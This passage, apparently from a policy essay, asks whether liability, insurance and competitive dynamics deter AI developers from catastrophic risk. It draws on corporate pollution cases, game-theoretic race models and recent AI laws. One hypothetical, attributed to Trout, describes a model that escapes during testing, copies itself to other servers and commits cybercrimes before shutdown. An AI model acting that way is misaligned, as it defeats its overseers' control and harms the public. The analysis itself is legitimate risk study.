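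The best evidence comes from *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company has to pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's site. The decision changed little in parts of the country where courts already applied a narrow rule. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used plants in those places as a comparison and found that subsidiaries whose parents gained new protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%.

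Akey and Appel found no significant change in the plants' output or employment, but the plants cut abatement in their production processes, such as modifications to equipment, by 15% to 17%. Most of the change came from the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as one would expect if liability was the cause. Shares in the parent companies most exposed to the decision rose by about 1% around the court hearing, so investors seem to have understood what the protection was worth. The effect on pollution was fairly modest, though, and most plants kept most of their controls.

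Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of subsidiaries in a company was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies with more layers may differ from those with fewer in many other ways.

Oil companies can pass on the liability for sealing an old well by selling it. Sealing typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, and a small operator may go bankrupt before it pays. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells were especially likely to change hands and to end up with smaller companies. Idle wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026).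 Some of these sales have an innocent purpose, since a small operator with lower costs can keep an old well producing for longer.

An AI developer could similarly license a risky model to a small company and leave that company to deal with the public. Victims would then have to prove that the developer shared the blame.

### Two spin-offs

Monsanto and DuPont both moved old chemical liabilities into new companies. In 1997 Monsanto put its chemicals business and its PCB liabilities into a company called Solutia. *Solutia Inc.'s Chapter 11 Cases* (Henes, 2008) reports that Solutia's inherited obligations, including pensions and retired workers' medical care, cost it more than $100 million a year. Solutia filed for bankruptcy in December 2003, after a recession, rising costs and claims over PCBs in Anniston.

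Because of the spin-off, somebody else paid Monsanto's liabilities for a few years. In the bankruptcy settlement, Monsanto took back responsibility for all the injury claims that dated from before the spin-off and agreed to share the cost of cleaning up polluted sites.

DuPont created Chemours in 2015, while about 3,500 people were suing it over PFOA. Chemours took on many of DuPont's environmental liabilities and paid its parent a $3.91 billion dividend, according to Potter Anderson's *The Chemours Company v. DowDupont Inc*. Four years later Chemours sued, alleging that DuPont had badly underestimated the liabilities. DuPont had put the 3,500 claims at $128 million, less than a fifth of the $670.7 million for which they settled (Willams, 2019). Chemours also cited a clean-up near Cape Fear in North Carolina, which DuPont had expected to cost $2 million and Chemours thought would more likely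 cost $200 million (Claims Journal, *Chemours Calls DuPont Clean-Up Estimates 'Spectacularly' Off*, 2019).

No court decided whether these allegations were true. A judge sent the dispute to private arbitration, the Delaware Supreme Court (2020) upheld that decision, and the companies later settled. Chemours officials had argued that more than $2.5 billion of environmental liabilities crippled the company from the start (Insurance Journal, 2021). But Chemours has survived, and DuPont helped pay for the North Carolina settlement in 2026.

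Spin-offs are therefore unreliable protection against liability when the parent company survives and still has money. But they delay payment, and delay did the most to weaken the threat of liability against DuPont in 1984. For a harm of $1 trillion, it would hardly matter whether victims could hold the parent liable, because few parents could pay that much either.

### Would strict liability help?

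In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a Future of Life Institute proposal, Tsalidis (2026) argues that developers of the most powerful AI should be strictly liable, like people who carry on other ultrahazardous activities. They would have to pay for any catastrophe they caused, even if they had not been careless. Victims would no longer have to show exactly which precaution the company had neglected, which is hard to do when only the company understands its model.

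Strict liability raises π, the chance of punishment in the deterrence rule, but it cannot raise L above what the firm owns. It can even lead a judgment-proof firm to take less care than it would under negligence, the usual rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Suppose the firm worth $10 billion could halve its 1% risk for $80 million. Under strict liability, this would reduce its expected payment from $100 million to $50 million, saving less than the measure costs, so the firm would refuse. Under negligence, if the courts regarded the measure as reasonable care, taking it would save the firm the whole $100 million, so it would be worth the cost.

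A negligence rule also has weaknesses. Courts have to know which precautions were reasonable, and a careful firm pays nothing for the risk that remains. In the example, the firm could take its $80 million precaution and go ahead with a project that still has a 0.5% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm.

A firm can be held liable even if every competitor is equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost, so the court held the tugboat's owner liable. Kierans and colleagues think voluntary AI safety standards could gain legal force in the same way, since a court might treat them as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

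### Punishing the near miss

The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested collecting the money earlier. If the same carelessness that could cause a catastrophe first causes a smaller accident, the court would make the firm pay for the damage and add punitive damages for the much worse thing that might have happened. The extra damages would be

D = p × H / q

where p is the chance of the catastrophe, H is its harm and q is the chance of the smaller accident. If the firm's project has a 20% chance of causing such an accident, D is $10 billion divided by 0.2, or $50 billion. A firm worth $10 billion could not pay that, but its expected payment would rise from $0.1 billion to about $2 billion. A firm worth more than $50 billion could bear the full amount and would have good reason to take the catastrophe seriously.

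The proposal works only if near misses are fairly common and have the same causes as the catastrophe. If the smaller accident were no more likely than the catastrophe, the firm's expected payment would at most double. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. U.S. courts would face a legal obstacle too, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Heavy penalties for near misses would give companies more reason to hide them, and Cruise hid from regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian when much less was at stake.

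### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 insured himself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. The government can require him to buy it anyway. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000. If he must buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so he pays for five times as much of the expected harm.

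For the firm worth $10 billion, a policy covering $100 billion would cost about $1 billion at a 1% risk. A safety measure that halved the risk would then save the firm $500 million in premiums, compared with $50 million in expected damages if it were uninsured. But full cover for $1 trillion would cost $10 billion, everything the firm owns, so a rule requiring it would stop the project. That would be the right result unless the project was worth more than the harm it risked but would earn the money only later.

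From 2001, Texas required oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. Violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Some small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the business. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that most of the production moved to larger firms with better records. These changes are good evidence that the small drillers had relied on bankruptcy to limit their losses. Drilling is also an easy case for an insurer, which can look at thousands of wells and each driller's history.

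Compulsory insurance may make firms less careful if insurers cannot see how much care they take. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Once it has the policy, it may skip extra inspections or better training, because the insurer would bear the loss and would not notice in time to raise the premium. Without insurance, the utility would at least have its own $200 million at risk.

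Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this problem to frontier AI. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so his industry stands to gain from a mandate, but he is frank about cases where insurers did harm. Some set prices too low in order to win customers, and some encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. He expects insurers to improve safety only under several conditions:

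- The firms' existing incentives must be poor. Trout thinks AI firms' are, because of limited assets, the race for market share, and founders who tend to be overconfident.
- The policy should cover catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers already punish many faults in the products they buy, which leaves insurers less to correct.
- The insurer must watch its clients closely, charge risky ones more and be willing to refuse them.
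- One specialized insurer should cover the few leading developers. It could then pay for safety research that helps them all, and no rival insurer could undercut it. Trout would prefer a mutual, which the developers would own together.

Trout doubts that such an insurer will appear without a government mandate. He thinks the mandate should also stop developers from using a "pure captive", an insurance company that covers only its owner, since that would leave the risk with the developer. He accepts that insurance can only deal with accidents, not deliberate attacks.

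These conditions are demanding, and the third may be the hardest to meet. An insurer can check whether a developer has secured its computers or run certain tests, but nobody has enough experience of AI catastrophes to know how much those measures reduce the danger. Trout's insurer might still help by making several competitors accept the same inspections, even if its prices were little better than guesses.

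### The nuclear industry's pool

The nuclear industry already has a version of this arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of an American reactor buys private insurance for its own site, with coverage of about $500 million in 2024. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brought the total available to about $16 billion. Above that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides how to help the victims.

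The pool gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety, which fits the history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But an operator that causes an accident pays no more per reactor into the second layer than one that did nothing wrong, so the pool by itself does little to punish carelessness, and that job is left to the inspections and individual premiums.

Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap gets money to victims quickly but does not limit the harm. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima nuclear disaster would cost about $190 billion, almost twelve times the American pool. If five AI developers promised $10 billion each, they would cover 5% of a $1 trillion harm.

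The origin of the Act is also a rare example of companies refusing to risk a catastrophe. In the 1950s, Westinghouse and other manufacturers were unwilling to build reactors without protection from liability, because one accident could have ruined them. Congress wanted a nuclear industry, so it removed the fear of ruin that had restrained these firms. However, reactors were a small part of Westinghouse's business at the time, so building them would have meant risking a large business for a small gain. A company that only makes AI would have to give up its whole business to show the same restraint.

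### What the law threatens in late 2026

Nobody has yet required AI developers to join such a pool. Their main legal risk in the United States comes from ordinary lawsuits. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that OpenAI faces a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability if they regarded AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was negligent in testing, releasing or monitoring its model, and nobody has settled what reasonable care requires. Another law professor, Anat Lior, was more hopeful that courts could infer fault from the circumstances, as they might if a driverless car ran a red light.

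California and New York have added fines, but these are tiny relative to the harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report serious incidents and publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they will respond. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the fine for a violation is at most a thousandth of the smallest financial loss that counts as catastrophic.

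New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. These fines might persuade a developer to file a report on time, especially if a violation would also embarrass it, but they could not make it give up a profitable model.

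Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. From December 2026, a separate directive will make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective AI software. In 2025, European lawmakers abandoned a further directive on AI liability.

### When nobody is left to sue

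A court can make a firm pay more for a greater harm, but no more than the firm owns. If a disaster destroys the courts or the people who would have sued, the firm pays nothing. Liability therefore gives the firm no reason to prevent such a disaster, though its managers would have the strongest personal reason to do so.

Supporters of liability can reply that a company's precautions can reduce several risks at once. Calo thinks negligence law can push AI firms towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security, and some of those controls would also make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the firm worth $10 billion expects, besides its 1% risk of catastrophe, three smaller accidents that would cost it $1 billion each. A safety system that costs $1 billion and halves every risk would save it $1.5 billion on the smaller accidents alone, so the firm would buy the system even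 if it ignored the catastrophe.

However, if the system did nothing to prevent the smaller accidents, the firm would save at most $50 million and would not buy it. The reply therefore depends on how much the same precautions prevent both kinds of accident. Trout imagines a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Better security would help against both that escape and a worse one. But a company that spends its safety budget on stopping a chatbot from giving bad medical advice may do little to contain a model that could escape. Lawsuits over everyday harms could even divert money from preventing rarer ones.

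Insurance does not solve the extreme case either, even though the company pays its premiums in advance, because an insurer has no reason to charge for a disaster that would leave nobody to make a claim. Shavell's other remedies include safety regulation and criminal penalties, which a government can apply to dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt. California barred Waymo from the freeways without having to wait for a lawsuit. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model.

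## Would firms race towards a disaster that would destroy them too?

If an AI system ended civilization, the result would be a shared catastrophe, a disaster that harms every competitor no matter which one caused it. By contrast, the head of a tobacco company can choose not to smoke, and the DuPont managers who met in Wilmington did not have to drink the water in Little Hocking. AI executives could not avoid the harm by retiring, and it would reach them even if no court held them liable. Many people therefore expect AI firms to be more careful than the makers of cigarettes or chemicals.

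Scientists have faced a similar choice before. In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air or the oceans and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote in his memoir that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. He later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million, and the project continued when the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the main danger was that the physicists' theory was wrong. In an early hydrogen bomb test, the designers misjudged one ingredient of the fuel, and the explosion was two and a half times as large as they had calculated.

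Fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere led the Manhattan Project to study the danger and set a limit on the risk, but not to stop. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after the surrender of Germany, the rival its physicists feared most. Even in 1946, a report by three of the physicists judged ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", according to *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025). The German armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the same fear had made Hitler less keen on a bomb, though Germany also had more practical reasons not to build one.

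### How a shared loss can cancel out

Economists usually expect a larger possible loss to make people wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, argues that this can fail when everyone in a race would suffer the same loss. Two competitors, which Tan mostly pictures as the United States and China, are trying to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. Their expected payoffs are

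first to deploy = q × (1 − S) × V − (1 − q) × D − I

second = q × S × V − (1 − q) × D

where q is the chance that the AI is safe, V is the value of the prize, S is the share of it that goes to the second competitor, D is the loss that each suffers in a catastrophe and I is the cost of deploying. The term containing D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a competitor compares going first with going second. Each will deploy as soon as

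V > I / (q × (1 − 2S))

Suppose that q is 80%, I is 10 and the winner takes everything. A competitor will deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5, whether D is 500 or 5,000. If it counted the full danger to itself, it would deploy only for a prize of at least 137.5 when D is 500, or 1,262.5 when D is 5,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, where firms race for a prize too small to justify the risk, the "suicide region". The region widens as D grows because the upper threshold rises while the lower one stays at 12.5.

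In nuclear deterrence, a country that holds its fire survives if its enemy also holds back, so a more destructive war gives both a stronger reason not to shoot first. In Tan's model, by contrast, a competitor that holds back is no safer, because the other deploys instead.

Unlike the harm from a shared disaster, a penalty that only the careless firm pays does not cancel out of its decision. Tan suggests making developers deposit money before they deploy an AGI and forfeit it if they have no independent safety certificate. With two competitors, the deposit would have to be twice D to make a developer as careful as society would want, and he concedes that nobody could deposit enough to match the harm of global ruin. But in his model even a small deposit would delay deployment a little, which is more than the prospect of global ruin does.

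Sharing the prize would also weaken the incentive to race. If the second competitor could expect 40% of it, the threshold for deploying would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, and with equal shares there would be no reason to hurry. The assumption that the winner takes everything is a forecast about AGI, since several AI companies sell broadly comparable models today.

### How much danger does one more firm add?

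The cancellation is exact only if the danger stays the same when one competitor holds back. This condition matters a lot, as an example with invented figures (not Tan's) shows. A rival is already racing, with a 20% risk of ruining everyone. A second firm is deciding whether to enter. The prize is worth 100, entry costs 10, and the two firms would have equal chances of winning.

If the firm stays out, its expected payoff is −0.2D. If it enters and the risk stays at 20%, its expected payoff is

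0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 − 0.2D = 30 − 0.2D

Entering is better by 30, however large D is. But if a second racer raises the risk from 20% to 25%, the firm's expected payoff from entering is 27.5 − 0.25D. Entering is then better only if 0.05D is less than 27.5, so D must be below 550.

| Risk of ruin if the firm enters | Entering pays if D is |
|---|---|
| 15% | Any size, and the gain grows with D |
| 20% (no change) | Any size |
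| 21% | Below 2,950 |
| 25% | Below 550 |
| 40% | Below 100 |

Restraint therefore depends on how much risk the firm thinks it adds. An executive who believes that entry adds five percentage points to the risk of extinction should stay out if they consider extinction more than 5.5 times as bad as winning is good. Most people would consider it far worse. So an executive who fears extinction and enters anyway probably believes the firm adds very little risk or even reduces it.

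In Polborn's model, fear of a shared catastrophe can restrain the leading developer but not the ones behind it. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe happens if the most powerful version crosses an unknown threshold. A developer that is behind adds no danger by catching up, so it has no reason to hold back. One that pulls ahead does add danger, and it bears the full loss if it goes too far, because "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die." If all the others have already dropped every restriction, a firm is right to believe that keeping its own would lose it ground without making anyone safer.

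A firm can also increase the risk by making its rivals hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that this is one reason it is not in a competitor's own interest. Suppose accidents in the firm's own laboratory add one point to the risk and the rival's haste adds another four. A manager who considers only the firm's own accidents will think that entering is worthwhile up to a D of 2,950, when the true limit is 550.

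One firm's restraint could also lower the risk by delaying deployment. Tan assumes that AI becomes safer with more research time, yet he compares going first with going second as if the first deployment would happen at the same time either way. If safety research removed about 40% of the remaining risk each year, and one firm's restraint delayed the first deployment by six months, a 20% risk would fall to less than 16%. D would then no longer cancel out of the comparison, and a large enough D would justify holding back.

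### Does the number of firms matter?

Mattias Polborn has reached opposite answers to this question with two different models. In his 2025 paper, a race between two developers is the worst case. Suppose that the prize is worth a tenth as much to each developer as it would lose in a catastrophe, and that a technology 10% more powerful than a single rival's is about a third more likely to win. Two developers then accept a 6.7% risk of catastrophe even in the safest stable outcome, while ten accept about 3.4%. If the same 10% advantage makes winning 17 times as likely, the figures are 42% and 34%. (Polborn's simplified formula gives lower risks for ten developers, but it tests only whether a slight loosening of restrictions would pay, and a larger one can pay when a slight one does not.)

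Adding rivals reduces risk-taking in this model because a small increase in power is less likely to put a developer ahead of all of them, while the developer would still lose just as much in a catastrophe. A single developer, however, would have no reason to take any risk, since it would win anyway.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds instead that the danger grows with the number of firms. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, they devote a larger part of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. This trade-off seems closer to the choice AI companies face, because a researcher or a computer chip can work on only one thing at a time. In practice, though, the total has not been fixed, since investors have invested heavily in AI. In both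 models, the danger stems from competition between firms.

The 2026 paper also identifies a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the entry example with D at 500, a firm with no rivals and a 20% risk of ruin would expect to lose 30 by developing AGI, so it would not start. If a rival is already racing, the firm expects to lose 100 by staying out but only 97.5 by entering, even though its entry raises the risk to 25%. It therefore enters, although it would have preferred that there be no race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate" and hope to win.

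In this model, giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make development safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the money on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety before speed might also encourage private firms to be more careful.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Tan about promises. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less need to hurry, and all of them may end up better off. The promise has to be hard to break, because competitors have little reason to slow down if the firm could withdraw it next year. Self-interest could also explain the AI companies' calls for regulation in September 2026, since in the model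 a rule that binds everyone lets each firm spend more on safety without falling behind.

### When mutual restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, challenges Tan most directly. In its model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either chooses the faster pace, the added danger lowers both countries' expected payoffs by c. A country that keeps to the normal pace against a faster rival still has some chance x of finishing first, but x is less than one half.

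Suppose that A is 100, B is zero and x is 20%. The first country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 50 | 20 − c |
| Race | 80 − c | 50 − c |

If c is less than 30, the country does better to race whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both race, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is more than 30, the country still races against a racing rival, but it prefers to go slowly if its rival does. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither gains by breaking it. In general, this happens when

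c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

Tan's result appears in the right-hand column of the table. When the rival is racing, the country gains 30 by racing too, whatever the value of c. The models differ only in the left-hand column, where restraint by both sides avoids the danger. Tan explains this difference by noting that Abraham and colleagues describe countries that can still choose whether to start a race, while he describes a race that is already under way.

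AI companies fit neither description perfectly. They are racing, but none has to treat its competitors' next step as inevitable, because each larger model requires a new decision and a lot of new equipment. Tan's model best describes the last few weeks before somebody deploys a decisive system, when a firm may have good reason to think that its rival will deploy regardless of what it does. The RAND model better describes the years before that, provided firms can check what their competitors are doing.

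*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, applies similar reasoning to what AI executives have said about the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) calculates that mutual restraint becomes stable when the chance of doom exceeds

W / (W + D)

where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, have both put the risk at 10% or more. By their own estimates, then, each should prefer a reliable agreement to stop over breaking one, unless they think that winning would be more than a ninth as good as doom would be bad.

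Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly describe the international race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma" and think cooperation is achievable. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Mutual restraint can be stable without being likely, however. Racing by everyone is also stable in the RAND model however large c is, and a country that merely suspects its rival of racing may start racing itself. Trust becomes harder with more competitors. If each party is 95% likely to keep an agreement, it holds about 90% of the time between two parties but only 60% of the time between ten. Competitors can also become so afraid of losing that they accept the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials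 might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Ordinary profits are another obstacle to restraint, and probably the one that matters most to companies. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a race of many rounds, in which each side earns something from its technology in every round before AGI arrives. If c is 40, which would make mutual restraint stable in the simple game, and AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if a lone racer earns less than 2.5 extra per round. An AI company that gains customers every time it releases a stronger model could therefore break an agreement even if it feared the final outcome enough to want one.

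### Would executives risk their own lives?

These models treat a firm as a single player with a single loss, so they don't separately count its executives' fear of their own deaths, which might be stronger than their fear of losing profit. Even so, a large enough fortune could outweigh that fear, because each executive has only one life to lose. Economists use the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs to estimate how much they value small reductions in their risk of death. Polborn uses $10 million per life as an example, which would make one extra percentage point of risk a personal cost of $100,000 to an executive. Even an executive who valued their own life a thousand times as highly would count that risk as a cost of only $100 million, while each Anthropic co-founder's shares were worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. At $10 million per life, the same extra risk to all eight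 billion people would cost $800 trillion.

A shared catastrophe is therefore still an externality, even though it also kills the people who cause it. Most executives presumably also care about their families and humanity, and this may restrain them more than fear for themselves. But that restraint would come from conscience rather than the self-interest on which the argument relies.

Self-preservation can be a reason to go faster. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone now alive will eventually die, but superintelligence might cure ageing. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, or 400 if superintelligence goes well, would increase their life expectancy by accepting any risk of immediate death below 90%. Bostrom concludes that a high chance of catastrophe is often worth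 accepting from the point of view of existing people.

Whether it makes sense to wait depends on age and health. Suppose that five more years of research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. A healthy person with a 5% chance of dying in those years would have an 85.5% chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits, compared with 80% if the company deployed at once. An old or sick person with a 40% chance of dying in those years would have only a 54% chance, and would prefer not to wait. A young executive who only wanted to live as long as possible should therefore favour delay, if it made AI that much safer.

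*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, another forum post, finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. If it is right, an executive's wish to survive is a poor safeguard for everyone else. A chief executive of 70 might benefit from taking a gamble that is terrible for a child of eight, who has far more to lose and no say in the decision. In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström calls arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

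### Disbelief and confidence

Perhaps executives have not made any of these calculations. Häggström rejects the idea that they are unaware of the danger, since Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%, and Altman has spoken of "lights out for all of us". But people can repeat a number without acting as if it were true. The bankers who kept their shares until the 2008 crash had a large personal stake in avoiding it, but this did little to restrain them because they did not expect it.

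*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strategic explanations are overdone. It suggests that some executives do not fully believe their own warnings, and that researchers who casually trade estimates of doom at work have grown used to risks that would horrify other engineers. Bridge builders, for example, aim for less than one chance in 100,000 of a serious structural failure over fifty years. The supplement also points to a selection effect, since people who thought in 2015 that superintelligence would be very hard to control did not found OpenAI. It acknowledges that its account of what executives privately feel is a guess.

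Inventors have harmed themselves with their own inventions. Thomas Midgley, who insisted that the lead in petrol was safe, gave himself lead poisoning, and the rocket pioneer Max Valier died when one of his engines exploded in 1930. People can therefore misjudge a danger even when it threatens them, though we can't tell from a few famous cases how often this happens.

Confidence in one's own care has a more exact place in the theory. If a firm thinks that its AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, Tan's model gives it an extra reason to go first, which he calls the "saviour premium":

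D × (q_own − q_rival)

If a firm thinks its own AI has a 15% risk of causing catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% risk, its extra gain from going first (the saviour premium) is 25 when D is 500 and 250 when D is 5,000. So the firm that worries most about catastrophe may have the strongest reason to race. Tan doubts that a serious but survivable AI accident would slow the race by itself, because a higher estimate of D would still cancel out. If each firm believed its own AI was the safest, the accident could speed up the race, since a higher D increases the saviour premium.

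The history of the leading companies fits this account fairly well. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each new company may have been sincere, but at most one of the four can be the most careful, and the new companies added competitors to the race.

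### What would tell the explanations apart?

A company can be trapped in a race, doubtful about the danger, proud of its own precautions and hopeful about curing disease, all at the same time. But each motive leads to a different prediction about what the company would do if its circumstances changed.

| Main motive | If all rivals verifiably paused | If an accident made the danger clearer |
|---|---|---|
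| Fear of losing the race | Would pause too | Would keep racing but press harder for common rules |
| Disbelief | Would resist, seeing a cost and no benefit | Would slow down |
| Confidence in its own care | Would pause if rivals could not use the time to catch up | Might speed up to stay ahead of them |
| Hope of great benefit | Would resist a long pause | Would slow down only if delay made success much likelier |

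Public statements are weak evidence of motive because they are easy to make. Musk said in June 2025 that AI was coming whether or not he took part, so "you can either be a spectator or a participant." That sounds as if he felt caught in a race, but he added that he would like to be alive to see it happen even if it turned out badly, which sounds more like curiosity. Many engineers now say that China would build superintelligence if their own company did not. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book objects that OpenAI's founders did not give this reason at the start. This suggests that rivalry with China was not the original motive, though it could have become a real one since.

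Companies' private records would be more useful. If a company's managers believed its public estimates of the danger, the same figures should appear in board papers, investment plans and decisions about when to release a model. Researchers could also ask staff to estimate the risk from their own company's AI and from each competitor's, before and after a serious accident. If employees at every company rated their own AI as the safest, their confidence that they were being careful would explain part of the race. Executives' personal choices may reveal less than the mortgage traders' housing decisions did, because someone who expects the end of the world has no obvious asset to sell.

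A company with a secure lead would provide another test. Tan expects that if reliable monitoring showed that no rival could deploy an AGI for a long time, the leader would stop worrying about being overtaken and weigh the danger properly. If the leader still hurried, competition would be a poor excuse. Companies rarely know how far behind their rivals are, so the monitoring would have to be good. Tan also warns that a rival who learned that the leader was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

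The most revealing test of whether companies are racing only because their rivals are would be a conditional pledge. Each leading developer could sign a binding contract to limit dangerous development, which would take effect only if all the others signed and accepted inspections. A company racing only because of its rivals would lose almost nothing by signing, since the contract would not bind it alone. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the company might doubt the inspections, fear competitors in countries that had not joined, or worry that competition law forbids such agreements. Governments could remove the last of these reasons by explicitly permitting companies to sign.

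## What have AI firms done about the dangers they foresee?

The leading AI developers have no binding agreement to slow down together. But they have told the public what they fear and published policies on how they would respond. In the second half of 2026, two of them delayed training their most powerful models. So we can ask what they knew, what they could have done, what they chose and what changed that choice, as we can for Exxon and DuPont.

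### Warnings from the top

In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized it. These executives gave the warning themselves, whereas in most of the older cases it is hard to tell how much the people at the top understood.

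Some of their staff are worried too. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. A chance of that size is enough to count as foresight when the harm is so extreme. But the companies' evidence is weaker than Exxon's, because a 10% chance of extinction is a personal judgment, while Exxon's scientists forecast a temperature that anyone could later check. The companies have firmer findings about smaller dangers, such as models that can break into computer systems.

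Amodei himself has compared AI companies with cigarette and opioid companies. In a November 2025 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he said Anthropic publicizes its models' bad behaviour because AI companies could otherwise end up like those companies, which knew of dangers but did not talk about them or prevent them. By that standard, an AI company has to both disclose the dangers it knows about and prevent them, and disclosure is much easier.

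Critics suspect that the warnings are marketing. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and strict rules could burden smaller competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. Marketing can't explain why several of these executives gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. But people can sincerely warn of a danger without giving anything up. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and that same month he incorporated xAI to build them.

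### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first developer to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It listed dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards each would require. The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the original as a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards had made the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were late, the company would have to pause.

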